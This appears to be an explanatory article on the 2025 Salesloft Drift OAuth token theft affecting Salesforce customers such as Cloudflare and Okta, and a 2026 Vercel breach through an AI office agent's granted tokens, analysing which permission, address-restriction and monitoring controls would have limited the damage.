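Salesloft traced the breach to its GitHub account, which the attacker could access between March and June. According to the company's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker then downloaded code, moved into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

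Google's investigators found that an attacker exported large amounts of data from Salesforce from 8 to 18 August and searched it for passwords and access keys to other services (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The attacker also used tokens from the Drift Email add-on to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts connected to Drift were at risk. If Drift had been given domain-wide delegation, the attacker could have reached every mailbox in an organisation.

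Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed record of what happened in its own Salesforce account:

| Date in August | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | The attacker logs in with the stolen credential and lists the types of record |
| 13 | The attacker studies the structure of support cases and retrieves some of their data |
| 14 | The attacker counts accounts, contacts and users, and checks the limits on API use |
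| 16 | The attacker counts the support cases |
| 17 | The attacker exports the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20 | Salesloft cancels Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted passwords, logs or keys into messages to its support staff. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

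### Which limits would have reduced the harm

Narrower permissions might have prevented the largest loss. Cloudflare used Drift's chatbot to let website visitors contact it. The chatbot may have needed to create a contact or a support case, but it's hard to see why it would have needed to export the text of all existing cases. If Drift's connection had only been able to add records, the stolen credential would have been almost useless for stealing data. For a company whose chatbot looked up old cases to answer customers, a limit on the number of records per request would have been more realistic.

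Short-lived access tokens would have helped much less. The export took about three minutes, well within the life of a one-hour token, and Drift's connections also had refresh tokens, which Salesloft later revoked. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its Salesforce integrations every week. The attacker was active in Cloudflare's Salesforce system for less than five days, so the whole attack could have happened between two weekly replacements. Weekly replacement would help more against a thief who keeps a credential for months before using it.

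Monitoring had a better chance, because the attacker spent days exploring Cloudflare's records from an unfamiliar address before taking most of them. An alert on a new address or a large export could have exposed the intrusion. But an export alert would have had to block the export automatically, since nobody can investigate a warning and respond within three minutes.

The clearest evidence concerns restrictions on where a token can be used. Okta, the login company, also used Drift, and the attacker tried to access its Salesforce account with a stolen token. The attempt failed because Okta accepted calls from Drift only if they came from a listed range of network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this the most important control that prevented a breach. The token's scopes made no difference because the address restriction blocked the attacker first.

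Few companies had set up such a restriction. CyberScoop explains that it takes manual work and information from every supplier. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Drift had published its addresses before the attack, and that Gainsight, a customer management service that attackers broke into that October, had done the same. The attackers replayed Gainsight's tokens against other companies' Salesforce accounts, and the same controls protected Okta again. Okta sells tools for this kind of protection, but its account of the Drift attack matches what Google's investigators found.

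An address list doesn't stop someone who controls a supplier's servers, because calls sent from those servers come from an approved address, though this attacker didn't exploit that weakness. Binding a token to a cryptographic key, which Okta also recommends, also fails if the attacker can use the key on those servers. In either case, narrow permissions would still limit the damage.

| What the attacker did | What could have limited it |
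|---|---|
| Exported the text of support cases | Permission to add cases but not read old ones, or a limit on records per request |
| Used tokens away from Drift's servers | A list of allowed addresses, or tokens bound to a key |
| Explored Cloudflare's records for days | Alerts on unfamiliar addresses and unusual queries |
| Found working API tokens in the messages | Removing secrets from support cases, and short lifetimes for those tokens |

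Salesloft says it made a similar mix of improvements, replacing its tokens, improving its logging, shortening sessions on internal systems and reducing privileges to the lowest level each function needs.

### A similar breach in 2026

In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, disclosed a breach that began with an AI agent's access to Google Workspace. The agent was part of Context AI's Office Suite, which let users have agents create documents and act in their other apps. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) says that an attacker broke into the company's systems in March and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

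According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and read settings that customers had stored for their projects, which can include passwords and API keys. Customers can mark these settings as sensitive so that nobody can read them later, and the attacker got only unmarked ones. Vercel declared the incident closed in October.

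Neither company names the scopes or explains how a stolen token led to control of a whole account. The attacker may have used the token to read password-reset links in the user's mail. If so, a grant without mail access would have stopped the attack at its first step.

Vercel wasn't a customer of Context AI, so a review of Vercel's supplier contracts would have missed the connection. A list of the apps connected to its Google Workspace accounts should have shown it. Context AI shut down the Office Suite after the March break-in, but closing a product doesn't cancel the tokens its users have granted, which is another reason to look for apps nobody uses any more.

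Vercel could also have prevented the grant. According to Context AI, Vercel's settings seem to have let an employee approve broad access alone. *Controlling Cross-App Data Sprawl in Google Workspace* says that office software allowed this by default for many years. An administrator can require approval for new apps, but this may not remove access that employees have already granted. The Office Suite came out in June 2025, nine months before the theft, so unless the employee signed up late, at least one quarterly review could have found the grant.
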